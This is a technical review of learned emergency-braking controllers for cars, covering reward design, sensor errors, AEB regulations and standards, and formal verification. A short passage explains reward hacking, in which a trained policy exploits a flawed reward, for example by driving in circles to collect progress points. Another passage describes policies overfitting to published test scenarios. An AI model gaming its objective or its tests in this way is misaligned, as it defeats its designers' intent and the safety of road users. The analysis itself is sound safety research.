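At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) the left side is 0.333, and the condition holds only within 15.3 m of the pedestrian. Below 5 m/s (18 km/h) the left side is less than 0.1, so braking is never worthwhile. The next table compares these distances with the shortest distance from which full braking at 9.8 m/s² can still stop the car before the 3 m line that counts as a collision.

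| Speed | Collision unavoidable within | Braking pays within |
|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 3.9 m | never |
| 30 km/h | 6.5 m | 8.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.8 m | 13.3 m |
| 60 km/h | 17.2 m | 15.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 42.4 m | 21.3 m |

At 30 and 50 km/h, some braking earns more reward than none wherever the collision is unavoidable. At 60 km/h, the highest speed in training, the reward discourages braking within a band about 2 m wide. At 100 km/h the band would be 21 m wide, so reusing this reward function for faster roads would make the flaw much worse.

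The table compares braking with not braking at all, but the car can also wait and brake later. Since the penalty falls as the car gets closer, waiting can score higher even where the table looks reassuring. Take a car at 50 km/h with a pedestrian stepping out 12 m ahead:

| Response | Speed at the 3 m line | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 15 km/h | −101.65 |
| Full braking after 0.2 s | 30 km/h | −101.46 |
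| No braking | 50 km/h | −101.93 |

The reward function gives a higher reward to a collision at 30 km/h than to one at 15 km/h. It encourages some braking, but not the immediate full braking that would reduce harm most.

Discounting can reverse this ranking. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, delaying a collision by a tenth of a second reduces its penalty by about 1 point, far more than the 0.2 points that separate the first two responses. Immediate braking then scores best, but only because it postpones the collision, and a gentler impact still barely changes the score. Chae and colleagues do not list the discount factor among their settings. They report that the car braked fully in the collisions they considered unavoidable, so the flaw may not have affected the trained policy much, but they do not report the impact speeds needed to check this.

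A larger speed term would correct the ranking without relying on discounting. If the constant η were 0.1 instead of 0.01, braking at 60 km/h would improve the score at distances of 57 m or less, and immediate full braking would score best in the example.

### Checking a reward function before training

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks for reward functions. One check compares the total reward of two runs. If people agree that one run is better, the reward function should rank it higher too. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting because, for tasks with a definite end, they consider it part of the training method rather than the description of the task.

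"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examined 19 publications on learned driving, ten of them in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher, because the points for progress outweighed the collision penalty.

Another check measures how much risk a reward function allows by finding the crash probability at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. Real-world safety doesn't apply to one of the nine, which was written for a racing game, but it does apply to the other eight.

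Chae and colleagues' brake passes the first check, since the penalty is a few points for stopping and about 100 for a collision. It does less well on the risk check. At 50 km/h, the car can delay full braking until it is 12.8 m from the pedestrian. Stopping from there loses about 2 points, compared with 102 for a collision at that speed. A policy that maximised the undiscounted reward would therefore drive on if the chance of a collision were below about 2 per cent.

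Training can also exploit a flaw in the reward function in a way the designer did not foresee. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, although the policy only does what the function rewards. A common example is a vehicle that earns points for progress and drives in circles without ever arriving. An emergency brake could similarly stop for every pedestrian on the pavement if its reward function punished collisions but not unnecessary braking. To test a suspicious run for such a loophole, Knox and colleagues recommend changing only the undesirable part and recalculating the total reward. If the original run scores higher, the reward function encourages the bad behaviour.

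Other checks look for outcomes that the reward function leaves out. If the reward ignores the traffic behind, for example, the brake is not trained to avoid the rear collisions that Chen and colleagues studied. The choice of outcomes also depends on whose interests the designers consider, as in the three-vehicle reward of Wang and colleagues.

Designers rarely work through such questions in advance. Of the research groups that Knox and colleagues studied, eight described how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. A reward function tuned this way may suit only the situations and training method used for the tuning. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating the reward functions of driving systems apart from the eight manual checks,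 and considers some of those checks impractical in complex traffic. It suggests automatic searches for critical scenarios as a starting point.

### From hazard analysis to controller design

Ercan (2026), in *Safety analysis and deep reinforcement learning implementation*, a master's thesis at Istanbul Technical University, used hazard analysis to design a learned emergency brake. He combined STPA with cause tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, and followed ISO/PAS 8800, a guidance document on AI safety in road vehicles. The results informed the controller's available braking commands, reward function, training scenarios and operating limits. Ercan recorded these links so that engineers could trace a problem in testing back to the analysis.

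He then replaced the written braking rule in a MATLAB/Simulink simulation with learned controllers, leaving the simulated perception and vehicle dynamics unchanged. One controller used DQN, with a fixed set of braking commands, and the other used twin delayed DDPG (TD3), with a continuous range. The DQN controller earned high rewards in training, but in the tests it braked early and hard regardless of the situation. The TD3 controller braked more gradually as the risk developed.

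The DQN result shows that a careful hazard analysis and a high training reward do not guarantee sensible braking. It could mean that the reward function still gave early braking a higher reward than later braking, or that the controller could not handle the differences between the training and test scenarios. Recalculating the reward for the same runs with later braking would help show which explanation is right. Ercan concludes that the choice of algorithm strongly affects behaviour, but the two controllers also had different commands available. The comparison does not show how much the hazard analysis helped, because both controllers were developed using it.

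### Sensor errors and situations missing from training

A policy with a faultless reward function can also fail if its inputs are wrong. Chae's controller infers a pedestrian's movement from the last five positions. If each position had a random error of 10 cm, a speed calculated from two positions 0.1 seconds apart would have a typical error of 1.4 m/s, about the walking speed of an adult. Fitting a straight line through all five positions would reduce the error to about 0.3 m/s, but they span 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 m. The simulator added only slight noise to the positions, so the published collision rates are weak evidence of how the network handles this trade-off.

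*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for such weaknesses by experiment. The method divides a task into phases and tests the trained policy in each while disturbing the sensors, the actuators and the surroundings. The planned sensor disturbances include random noise, a view up to half blocked and a delay of up to five frames. On an emergency brake that takes ten readings a second, five frames would be half a second, almost the whole margin in the example at the start of the report.

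In a demonstration of the method, a simulated delivery drone had to fly around a tree, with 20 runs in each condition. The success rate fell from 100 per cent in still air to 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55 per cent at 9 m/s and 40 per cent at 18 m/s, a weakness that a trial in calm conditions would not have shown. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required minimum distance.

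The conclusion Senczyszyn and colleagues drew from the results is much weaker. They judged the drone safe to use in conditions like those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s, although one run in 20 had failed at that speed. They changed the reward function and added wind to the training, but did not report whether these changes worked. They also acknowledge that their method can miss rare failures and depends on how realistic the simulator is.

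Other hazards come from situations the developers left out. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to each stage of developing an end-to-end motorway driving system. It traces some unsafe commands to incomplete scene design, in which developers omit road layouts or traffic conditions and so bias the training data. Like DeepSTPA, the method depends on analysts noticing what is missing.

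In the training scenario of Chae and colleagues, a single pedestrian crosses the road and never stops halfway, turns back or follows another pedestrian. An ordinary walking speed of 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) is slower than any used in training. The simulated Euro NCAP tests did include that speed, but with plenty of time to react.

The road surface is harder to deal with. Chae and colleagues list road condition among the uncertainties in braking, but their controller receives only the car's speed and the pedestrian's position. Until the car brakes, these inputs are the same on wet and dry roads, although the stopping distance can double on a slippery surface. Adding wet roads to the training would not solve this by itself, because the policy would still have to respond the same way on both surfaces. It could brake early everywhere and make more unnecessary stops, or brake late and fail on wet roads.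 The controller therefore needs an estimate of the available friction as an input before it has to brake.

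## What do standards and regulators require of an emergency brake?

The US and UN tests for automatic emergency braking (AEB) take place on dry roads, so a controller with no estimate of friction could pass all of them. These performance tests check on a track whether a finished vehicle brakes in time, whatever software makes the decision. Process standards instead set out how engineers should analyse, build and check the system, and many of their rules assume that people wrote the software.

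### The US standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). As National Law Review explains, a vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles and 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians. Between 62 and 90 mph, the car must brake, but no test requires it to avoid the collision.

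The test procedure is milder than one might expect from the 62 mph (100 km/h) figure. With a stopped vehicle ahead, the car must stop by itself from up to 80 km/h. In the tests at 70 to 100 km/h, the tester also brakes moderately after the warning, and AEB must add the missing force. The stopping distances are still long, at 31 m from 80 km/h and 48 m from 100 km/h for a deceleration of 8 m/s².

Two tests cover false activation. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used at road works, and then between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration in either test. A car could therefore brake falsely at just under this limit for a second, lose almost 9 km/h, and still pass.

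### From the final rule to the proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, and several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. That November, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and denied the other requests. The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the Alliance argued that compliance is practically impossible with available technology, and it considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case is still pending.

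By September 2025, NHTSA was planning to give carmakers two more years to comply, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. The proposal, which NHTSA published on 24 November 2026, would move the deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. It would also clarify how far test speeds may deviate from their targets, and add checks that the system detects its own malfunctions and warns the driver.

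The delay is still only a proposal. NHTSA issued a notice of proposed rulemaking, with 60 days for public comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the rulemaking ends, as the Russian motoring site 110km.ru points out in *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026). FenderBender, a trade magazine for repair shops, nonetheless wrote that NHTSA "has extended" the deadline, and NHTSA's own press release has a similar headline.

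NHTSA bases the delay partly on preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles in its consumer rating programme. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates, test speeds or model names, so it is unclear whether most cars narrowly miss the requirement at 62 mph or many fail at much lower speeds. The case for a two-year delay depends on which is true.

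Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, because 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB and the industry had more than five years to comply. The first point is weak, since a car can have AEB and still fail the rule's tests. In the notice that Land Line quotes, NHTSA is concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. The group also finds it odd that the government is delaying the rule while speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. That is a better argument, although automated vehicles often carry more sensors than ordinary cars.

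The delay postpones a standard that NHTSA estimated would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million a year. More than three quarters of fatal pedestrian collisions happen in poor light, according to NHTSA figures that 110km.ru cites, so low-light performance is one of the most important things the standard tests.

### UN Regulation 152 and Euro NCAP

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA can test them afterwards. In the European Union and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. For AEB in cars and vans, the authority applies UN Regulation No. 152. Since July 2024, EU law has required all new cars to have AEB that responds to other vehicles, and since July 2026 it has also required AEB that responds to pedestrians and cyclists.

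| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest test speed towards a stationary vehicle | 100 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Required result | No contact | No contact up to about 40 km/h, then a limited impact speed |
| Pedestrian tests in darkness | Yes | No |
| Failed runs | None allowed | Up to 10% of runs with vehicles or pedestrians |

At 60 km/h, the UN regulation allows a car to hit a stationary vehicle at up to 35 km/h. Slowing from 60 to 35 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 11.5 m, so braking can start as late as a time to collision (TTC) of 0.69 seconds. To avoid contact, as the US standard requires, the car would have to start braking at 1.04 seconds. At ten scans a second, the later start allows three more scans to confirm that the obstacle is real. A brake tuned to the UN limits can therefore have fewer false activations than one tuned to the US standard with the same sensors, but it will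 also fail to prevent some collisions that the other would avoid.

Euro NCAP's ratings have no legal force, but carmakers want good scores because buyers see them. The programme gives points for avoiding a collision or reducing the impact speed. It also tests situations that the US standard does not cover, such as encounters with cyclists, motorcyclists and oncoming traffic at junctions. Its 2026 protocols add variations on the standard scenarios to check that a car also performs well when conditions differ from the published ones.

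### ISO 26262 and faults

None of these tests examines how the controller reaches its decision. NHTSA's proposed malfunction check would come a little closer to doing so, by requiring a warning light to appear within 15 seconds of starting the car or of a fault while driving, according to 110km.ru. But a policy that has learned to brake late has no fault to detect. The engineering standards treat faults and poor learned behavior as separate problems.

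ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how well the driver or others could control the outcome. Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Unintended full braking on a busy motorway could receive the highest rating on all three scales and so fall under level D.

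A failure to brake can receive a lower safety integrity level when AEB only assists a driver than it does in automated driving. The same trained braking network, with unchanged weights, could therefore need much stronger evidence in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car.

ISO 26262 works well for the computer that runs a learned policy, where engineers can, for example, add checks for memory errors that alter a weight. It fits the policy itself badly because it calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement to a part of the software and to measure how much of the code their tests have run. The code that evaluates a neural network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. One test input runs almost every line of it, so engineers can reach full code coverage without testing how the network responds to a slow pedestrian. They also cannot trace a requirement such as "brake fully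 within 0.1 seconds" to particular weights.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the specification or the system's abilities are inadequate for the situation. Examples include a camera blinded by low sun and a policy that never learned to handle a pedestrian who turns back. The standard divides driving situations into four areas.

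| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops in time, as tests have shown | Area 2: low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, as engineers have found |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has examined a certain junction, but the car would handle it | Area 3: a mix of shadow and road curve that nobody has considered makes the car brake fully |

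Engineers reduce area 2 by improving the system or by restricting its operational design domain, for example to roads with no pedestrians. They then test the known triggers again. To reduce area 3, they search for hazards that nobody has listed, through varied simulation and long periods of driving. They can never show that area 3 is empty, so the standard instead requires evidence that the remaining risk meets a criterion the developers set and justified in advance.

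In the simulated trials of Chae and colleagues, crossings at a TTC of 1.5 seconds or more belong in area 1 and those at 1.1 seconds in area 2, but these placements hold only for the simulator. The case of a pedestrian who turns back was in one of the unknown areas until somebody thought of it, and a test can now show whether the brake handles it.

SOTIF suits learned controllers better than ISO 26262 does, because the most worrying failures of these controllers involve no broken component. But it is hard to tell how much of area 1 a given test has established. An engineer can calculate whether a threshold rule that stops the car in time from 60 km/h will also do so from 50 km/h on the same road, but a neural network that succeeds at 60 km/h may fail at 50. Retraining can also change the policy's response to any situation. Developers who retrain a brake to handle one hazard in area 2 may create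 another in a situation they had already marked as safe, so they have to repeat the earlier tests.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

Neither standard was written mainly for neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It is a *publicly available specification*, which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists its main requirements: identifying hazards specific to the AI's behaviour, defining the boundaries of the AI component, checking the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring the system in use.

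The requirement to check data is easiest to apply to a perception network with a fixed set of labelled images. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), the policy's actions determine much of the data, which change as training proceeds. Chae and colleagues' system stored only the latest 10,000 steps, so an inspector who examined its memory after training would see only the last part of the data the network had learned from. To check coverage, the inspector would also need the simulator, the reward function, the range of starting situations and a record of the runs. Ercan followed ISO/PAS 8800 in designing his learned brakes, but his DQN controller still braked poorly.

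UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires developers to present a safety case and gives long lists of topics the case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and interaction with pedestrians. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no method. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. This allows for a learned policy, but leaves the developer and the assessor with the hardest decision, which is how much evidence is enough. UL 4600 is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so developers of an ordinary driver-assisting AEB would use it only by choice.

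Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, one of whom works for the automated driving company Wayve, argue that compliance with standards cannot by itself justify an end-to-end AI system, because validated standards for such systems do not yet exist. The same applies to a learned braking policy. A developer could follow all four documents and still not know how often it will fail to brake.

### How automated driving gets approved

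Regulators face this problem on a larger scale when AEB is part of a self-driving vehicle. In the United States, no federal agency approves such a vehicle's driving ability before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that the vehicle meets the federal standards or apply for an exemption. States can also require their own permits.

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have reported data and undergone independent assessment in return for easier exemptions. According to Mondaq, NHTSA expected few companies to take part. Industry groups thought the reporting burden outweighed the benefits, while the non-profit National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory. Exemptions have meanwhile become easier to obtain, because an interim rule of 31 July 2026 removed the requirement that the vehicles be built after the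 exemption took effect (Modern Action, *Temporary Exemption From Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, 2026).

On the day it withdrew AV STEP, NHTSA also proposed changes to FMVSS No. 135, the standard for brakes. In a vehicle without a brake pedal, testers would measure the stopping distance from the moment the driving system sends its electronic command. This tests the brakes fairly but excludes the time the controller takes to decide, so a policy that sent the command half a second late would get the same result as one that sent it on time.

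The EU requires approval in advance. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which initially covered only small production runs, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management system, and has the vehicle tested. The manufacturer must also report safety problems after the vehicle enters service. UN Regulation No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping on motorways, at up to 130 km/h and with a driver ready to take over. A broader UN regulation, which was due for a vote in June 2026, combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring in service.

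In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. A regulator still has to turn "careful and competent" into something measurable, such as the latest moment at which a good driver would brake for a pedestrian.

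### What a fixed test list shows about a learned policy

The scenarios in FMVSS 127 and UN Regulation 152 are public, and so are most of Euro NCAP's. A developer can rebuild them in a simulator and train a policy on them for thousands of runs. A pass on the track would then show that the policy had learned those scenarios and that the simulator was accurate enough for them, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the policy would behave in other situations.

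Engineers also tune hand-written rules to official tests, but a simple rule is harder to fit to the tests alone. Raising a single TTC threshold to pass the test at 100 km/h makes the car brake earlier on every road, and the extra false activations soon become noticeable. A network with thousands of weights can learn a separate response for each test and behave quite differently in conditions between them. A policy that uses camera images might also learn to rely on the appearance of the standard test dummy.

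FMVSS 127 makes such tuning harder by letting NHTSA test at any speed within set ranges. But a list of tests can miss a weakness even without tuning. The brake of Chae and colleagues passed every simulated Euro NCAP test but hit many of the pedestrians who set off when the car was closer than in those tests.

The two false-activation tests provide even less evidence. Suppose a policy brakes for no reason about once every 1,000 hours of driving. If these events occur at random, a ten-second test has a 1 in 360,000 chance of including one. The tests would reveal the problem only if the steel plate or the parked cars happened to trigger it.

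A track test is still useful because it tests the real sensors, software, brakes and tyres together, which none of the simulated trials did. Assessors could learn more from it by keeping some of the scenarios secret from the developer. The developer would first disclose the training scenarios and fix the policy's weights. The assessor would then choose new tests from the same operational design domain, for example with a different walking speed or a pedestrian who stops halfway. If the car did much worse in these than in the published tests, the policy would probably have been overfitted to the published ones. Once developers retrain the policy on a scenario it failed, that scenario is no longer an independent test and the assessor needs a new one.

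## Can a learned braking controller be proved safe?

A track test checks one speed and one distance at a time. Reachability analysis covers the gaps between tests by calculating what the controller would do from every state in a chosen range. It can prove that none of these states leads to a collision, but only in a mathematical model of the car and the road.

### Following a whole set of states

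A simulation starts from a single state, such as 20 m from an obstacle at 10 m/s. Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, such as all distances from 20 to 22 m combined with all speeds from 10 to 12 m/s. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute every output that the network can give for the states in the set.
2. Use the vehicle model to compute every state the car could be in one time step later.
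3. Check whether this new set overlaps the *unsafe set*, for example all states in which the distance has fallen to zero.

The *reachable set* contains all the states the car can enter from the starting set. If it never overlaps the unsafe set, no car that begins in the starting set can collide within the time analysed.

Testing sampled states cannot prove a controller safe, even when the samples are dense. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) divided the states of a simple two-variable control problem into 341,523 small cells and looked for every action the network could take in each. Testing 100 random states per cell missed one action, which a complete verification tool found.

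The network is the hardest part to analyse. In the simplest designs, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron's value is negative for some states in the set and positive for others, the analysis has to follow both cases, and the number of combinations can double with every such neuron. Exact analysis of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, and often takes too long even for networks of moderate size. For nonlinear vehicle models, exact reachable sets are also generally infeasible to compute, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

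Most tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains every state the modelled car can reach and some that it can't. Checking this set can't miss a violation in the model, but it can cause a false alarm if only the extra states overlap the unsafe set. Any overlap is therefore classed as "uncertain" rather than "unsafe".

### One step by hand

A *star set* describes a set of states with a few variables:

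x = c + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + …

Here c is the centre, the b's are fixed directions called basis vectors, and the α's can take any values that satisfy a list of linear constraints. In the example above, the centre is at 21 m and 11 m/s, the distance is d = 21 + α₁, and the speed is v = 11 + α₂, with both α's between −1 and 1.

Suppose a controller with a single neuron brakes at u = max(0, 2v − d) m/s². The affine part, 2v − d, becomes 1 − α₁ + 2α₂. An affine map changes only the centre and basis vectors of a star, so this step is exact and fast. The result ranges from −2 to 4, so the ReLU function splits the star in two. The car brakes at 1 − α₁ + 2α₂ m/s² in the part where this value is at least zero, and doesn't brake in the part where it is negative. Each part is again a star, with one more linear constraint on the same α's.

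The vehicle model then advances both parts by 0.1 seconds:

d′ = d − 0.1v  
v′ = v − 0.1u

Together, the two parts cover distances from 18.8 to 21.0 m and speeds from 10.0 to 11.8 m/s. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop from 11.8 m/s in 8.7 m, so it can still avoid a collision from every state in the set.

A cruder method would store only the range of each quantity. It would combine speeds of 10 to 12 m/s with braking of 0 to 4 m/s² and find new speeds from 9.6 to 12.0 m/s. The new speed could be 12.0 m/s only if a car travelling at 12 m/s didn't brake, but this controller always brakes at 2 m/s² or more at that speed. If the requirement were a speed below 11.9 m/s after one step, the cruder method would raise a false alarm. After a second step, its range of speeds is almost twice as wide as the true one, because the error carries over from one step to the next. Star sets avoid this by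 using the same α's for speed and braking, which preserves the connection between them.

The exact method takes more computation, since every split adds stars that the next step must process. A compromise is to replace all the stars after each step with the smallest box that contains them. This loses some connections between one step and the next but keeps those within a step.

### A verified emergency brake

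Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, applied both versions to an emergency brake that they had trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In the CARLA simulator, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h detects a stationary vehicle about 100 m ahead. The policy receives the distance and the speed, passes them through layers of 50 and 30 neurons, and outputs a brake force between 0 and 1. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts the brake force and the speed into an acceleration a. The vehicle model for each step of 1/15 second is

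d′ = d − v/15  
v′ = v + a/15

The safety requirement is that the time to collision (TTC) must be longer than the time full braking needs to stop the car, which is about v/12.5 seconds at speed v. As long as it is, full braking can still prevent the crash. The TTC is calculated here from the car's current acceleration as well as its speed. Tran and colleagues checked the inverse of the TTC because the TTC has no finite value when the car is going to stop in time.

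The analysis covered starting distances of 97 to 97.5 m and starting speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s (about 91 to 92 km/h). On an ordinary computer, analysing 50 steps took 831 seconds with the exact method and 104 seconds with the box method, which had almost no error for the first 45 steps. The brake met the requirement throughout an analysis of 60 steps, or 4 seconds.

An older method based on polyhedra could not prove this. The second network takes both the brake force and the speed as inputs, but that method computes them as separate sets, so it has to combine every brake force with every speed, as in the cruder method above. After two steps, its reachable set was too large to be useful. Other early tools also had large over-approximation errors, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

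Tran and colleagues then divided the distances from 10 to 100 m into nine ranges. For each range, they raised the highest starting speed until they could no longer prove safety over 50 steps. The table's last column, which is not from the paper, gives the highest speed from which immediate full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car within the shortest distance in the range.

| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe | Highest speed with immediate full braking |
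|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 14 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 20–30 m | 25 km/h | 64 km/h |
| 50–60 m | 54 km/h | 102 km/h |
| 90–100 m | 94 km/h | 137 km/h |

The car in the first section's example, at 50 km/h and 20 m from the obstacle, is far outside the proved region, although full braking would stop it with almost 8 m to spare. The policy may brake too gently at short distances, because its training always began at about 100 m. False alarms may also have made the proof fail, since each starting set was 10 m wide. The proved region is only where the method could prove safety, although Tran and colleagues describe it as the entire region in which the brake is safe.

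A more serious weakness is that the proofs cover only the first 50 or 60 steps. They show that full braking could still prevent a crash at that point, but not that the policy would brake hard enough afterwards. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the car started 97.3 m from the obstacle and took 128 steps, or 8.5 seconds, to stop 1.9 m short of it. Tran and colleagues considered 30 steps sufficient at 25 m/s because full braking takes 2 seconds from that speed, but their policy brakes much more gently. A complete proof would have to continue until every car in the set had stopped.

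### What the proof assumes

This proof assumes that the policy always receives the true distance and speed. A proof can allow for bounded sensor error by considering every input within that error of the car's true state. In the one-neuron example, errors of up to 0.5 m in distance and 0.25 m/s in speed could change the braking by up to 1 m/s², and the analysis would include this variation at every step. But such a bound does not cover a camera that fails to detect the obstacle.

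The vehicle model also has to be accurate. The full braking time that Tran and colleagues took from the simulated car implies a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary road tyres can normally provide. From 25 m/s, the model car can stop in 25 m, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 39 m. The model also has no brake delay, although a delay of 0.2 seconds, which Pan and colleagues assumed, would last three time steps. Tran and colleagues found that their model closely matched CARLA in some runs, but the error could be larger in others.

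Julian and Kochenderfer dealt with model error by adding a disturbance to the control input and computing how large it could be before the proof failed. In their example, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They proved that the car would always reach the top as long as the disturbance was no more than a quarter of the full control input. For an emergency brake, the same calculation could show how much weaker the brakes or more slippery the road could be before the proof failed.

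Safety is harder to prove when the obstacle is a pedestrian than when it is a parked vehicle. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from the car's path and can run at 4 m/s, the highest speed in Chae and colleagues' training. The pedestrian can enter the path in 0.5 seconds. As in the first section, the car must start braking by a TTC of v/(2a). For a proof to cover every movement the pedestrian might make, this time must be less than 0.5 seconds. With braking at 8 m/s², that limits the car to 29 km/h, even without allowing for the car's length.

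A brake proved safe even when pedestrians suddenly run into the road would have to slow the car for every pedestrian on a narrow pavement, and drivers would regard most of this braking as false activation. Developers could instead assume that pedestrians do not do this, but the proof would then not cover those who do. Verification can check the brake under either assumption, but choosing between them is part of validation and requires evidence about how pedestrians behave.

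A proof also covers only the stated requirement. A policy that brakes fully whenever it detects anything ahead could meet Tran and colleagues' requirement and still be unusable because of false activations. Developers would need a second requirement, for instance that the car must not brake at more than 2 m/s² when nothing is in its path.

### Proving a probability

An analysis that assumes the worst sensor error at every step may fail to prove anything about a controller that almost always works. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, therefore calculate limits on the probability of failure when the sensor noise is random.

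Their method trains a second neural network as a *barrier certificate*, a function B that assigns a number to every state. B must never be negative and must be at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any other state, its average value after the next step must be no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the starting state s₀ is then at most B(s₀). If B starts at 0.01, for example, it can reach 1 in at most 1 per cent of runs, because otherwise its average would have risen above 0.01.

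Training fits these conditions only at sample states, so a separate calculation has to prove that they hold everywhere. If the calculation finds states that violate the conditions, the program adds those states to the training data, then repeats the training and the calculation.

When a small risk recurs at every step, the chance of remaining safe forever may fall to zero. Zhi and colleagues then allow the average of B to rise by up to c per step and calculate a bound for a limited number of steps T:

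P(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − (B(s₀) + cT)/λ

Here λ is the lowest value that B may have in an unsafe state. If λ = 1, B(s₀) = 0.001 and c = 0.0001, the probability of safety is at least 99.5 per cent over 40 steps, or 4 seconds at ten decisions a second. Over an hour, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing. Such a bound might therefore be useful for a single emergency but not for a whole journey.

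Zhi and colleagues tried the method on four small control problems, none of them braking. In one, the controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart. They proved that it would always succeed with sensor noise of up to 0.01 in each input, but could not prove this for noise of up to 0.03, and simulations confirmed that it sometimes failed at that level. In all four problems, the simulated probabilities lay within the calculated bounds. Training a certificate for these bounds took between about 4 and 48 minutes on average.

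The method assumes that developers know the distribution of the noise and that each step's error is independent of the last. These assumptions poorly describe the errors that matter most in emergency braking. Low sun or a steel plate can cause sensor errors for many steps in a row, and the calculated probability would then be too optimistic.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

If a proof fails, developers still don't know whether the controller is dangerous. Blocking the last action before a collision may not prevent it, because the car may already be going too fast to stop, and retraining may introduce new faults elsewhere. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) propose a method called ReachECO that changes only the actions responsible for the collision.

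ReachECO runs a reachability analysis until some part of the reachable set leads to an unsafe state. It then works backwards one step at a time, looking for a different action after which the controller can keep the car safe in every case that may follow. When it finds one, it changes the controller to take that action and repeats the analysis from the earliest step that the change affects. This works because the controllers divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and assign a single action to each. An ordinary ReLU network, like the one that Tran and colleagues verified, has no such cells, so developers would first have to train a controller that does.

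One test used five controllers for a car that follows another vehicle travelling at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five in an average of 19 seconds, given only the set of collision states and with full braking as the only replacement action. It changed the action in 12.6 per cent of the cells. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues trained ordinary networks for another 200,000 steps aimed at safety, but none became completely safe in simulation.

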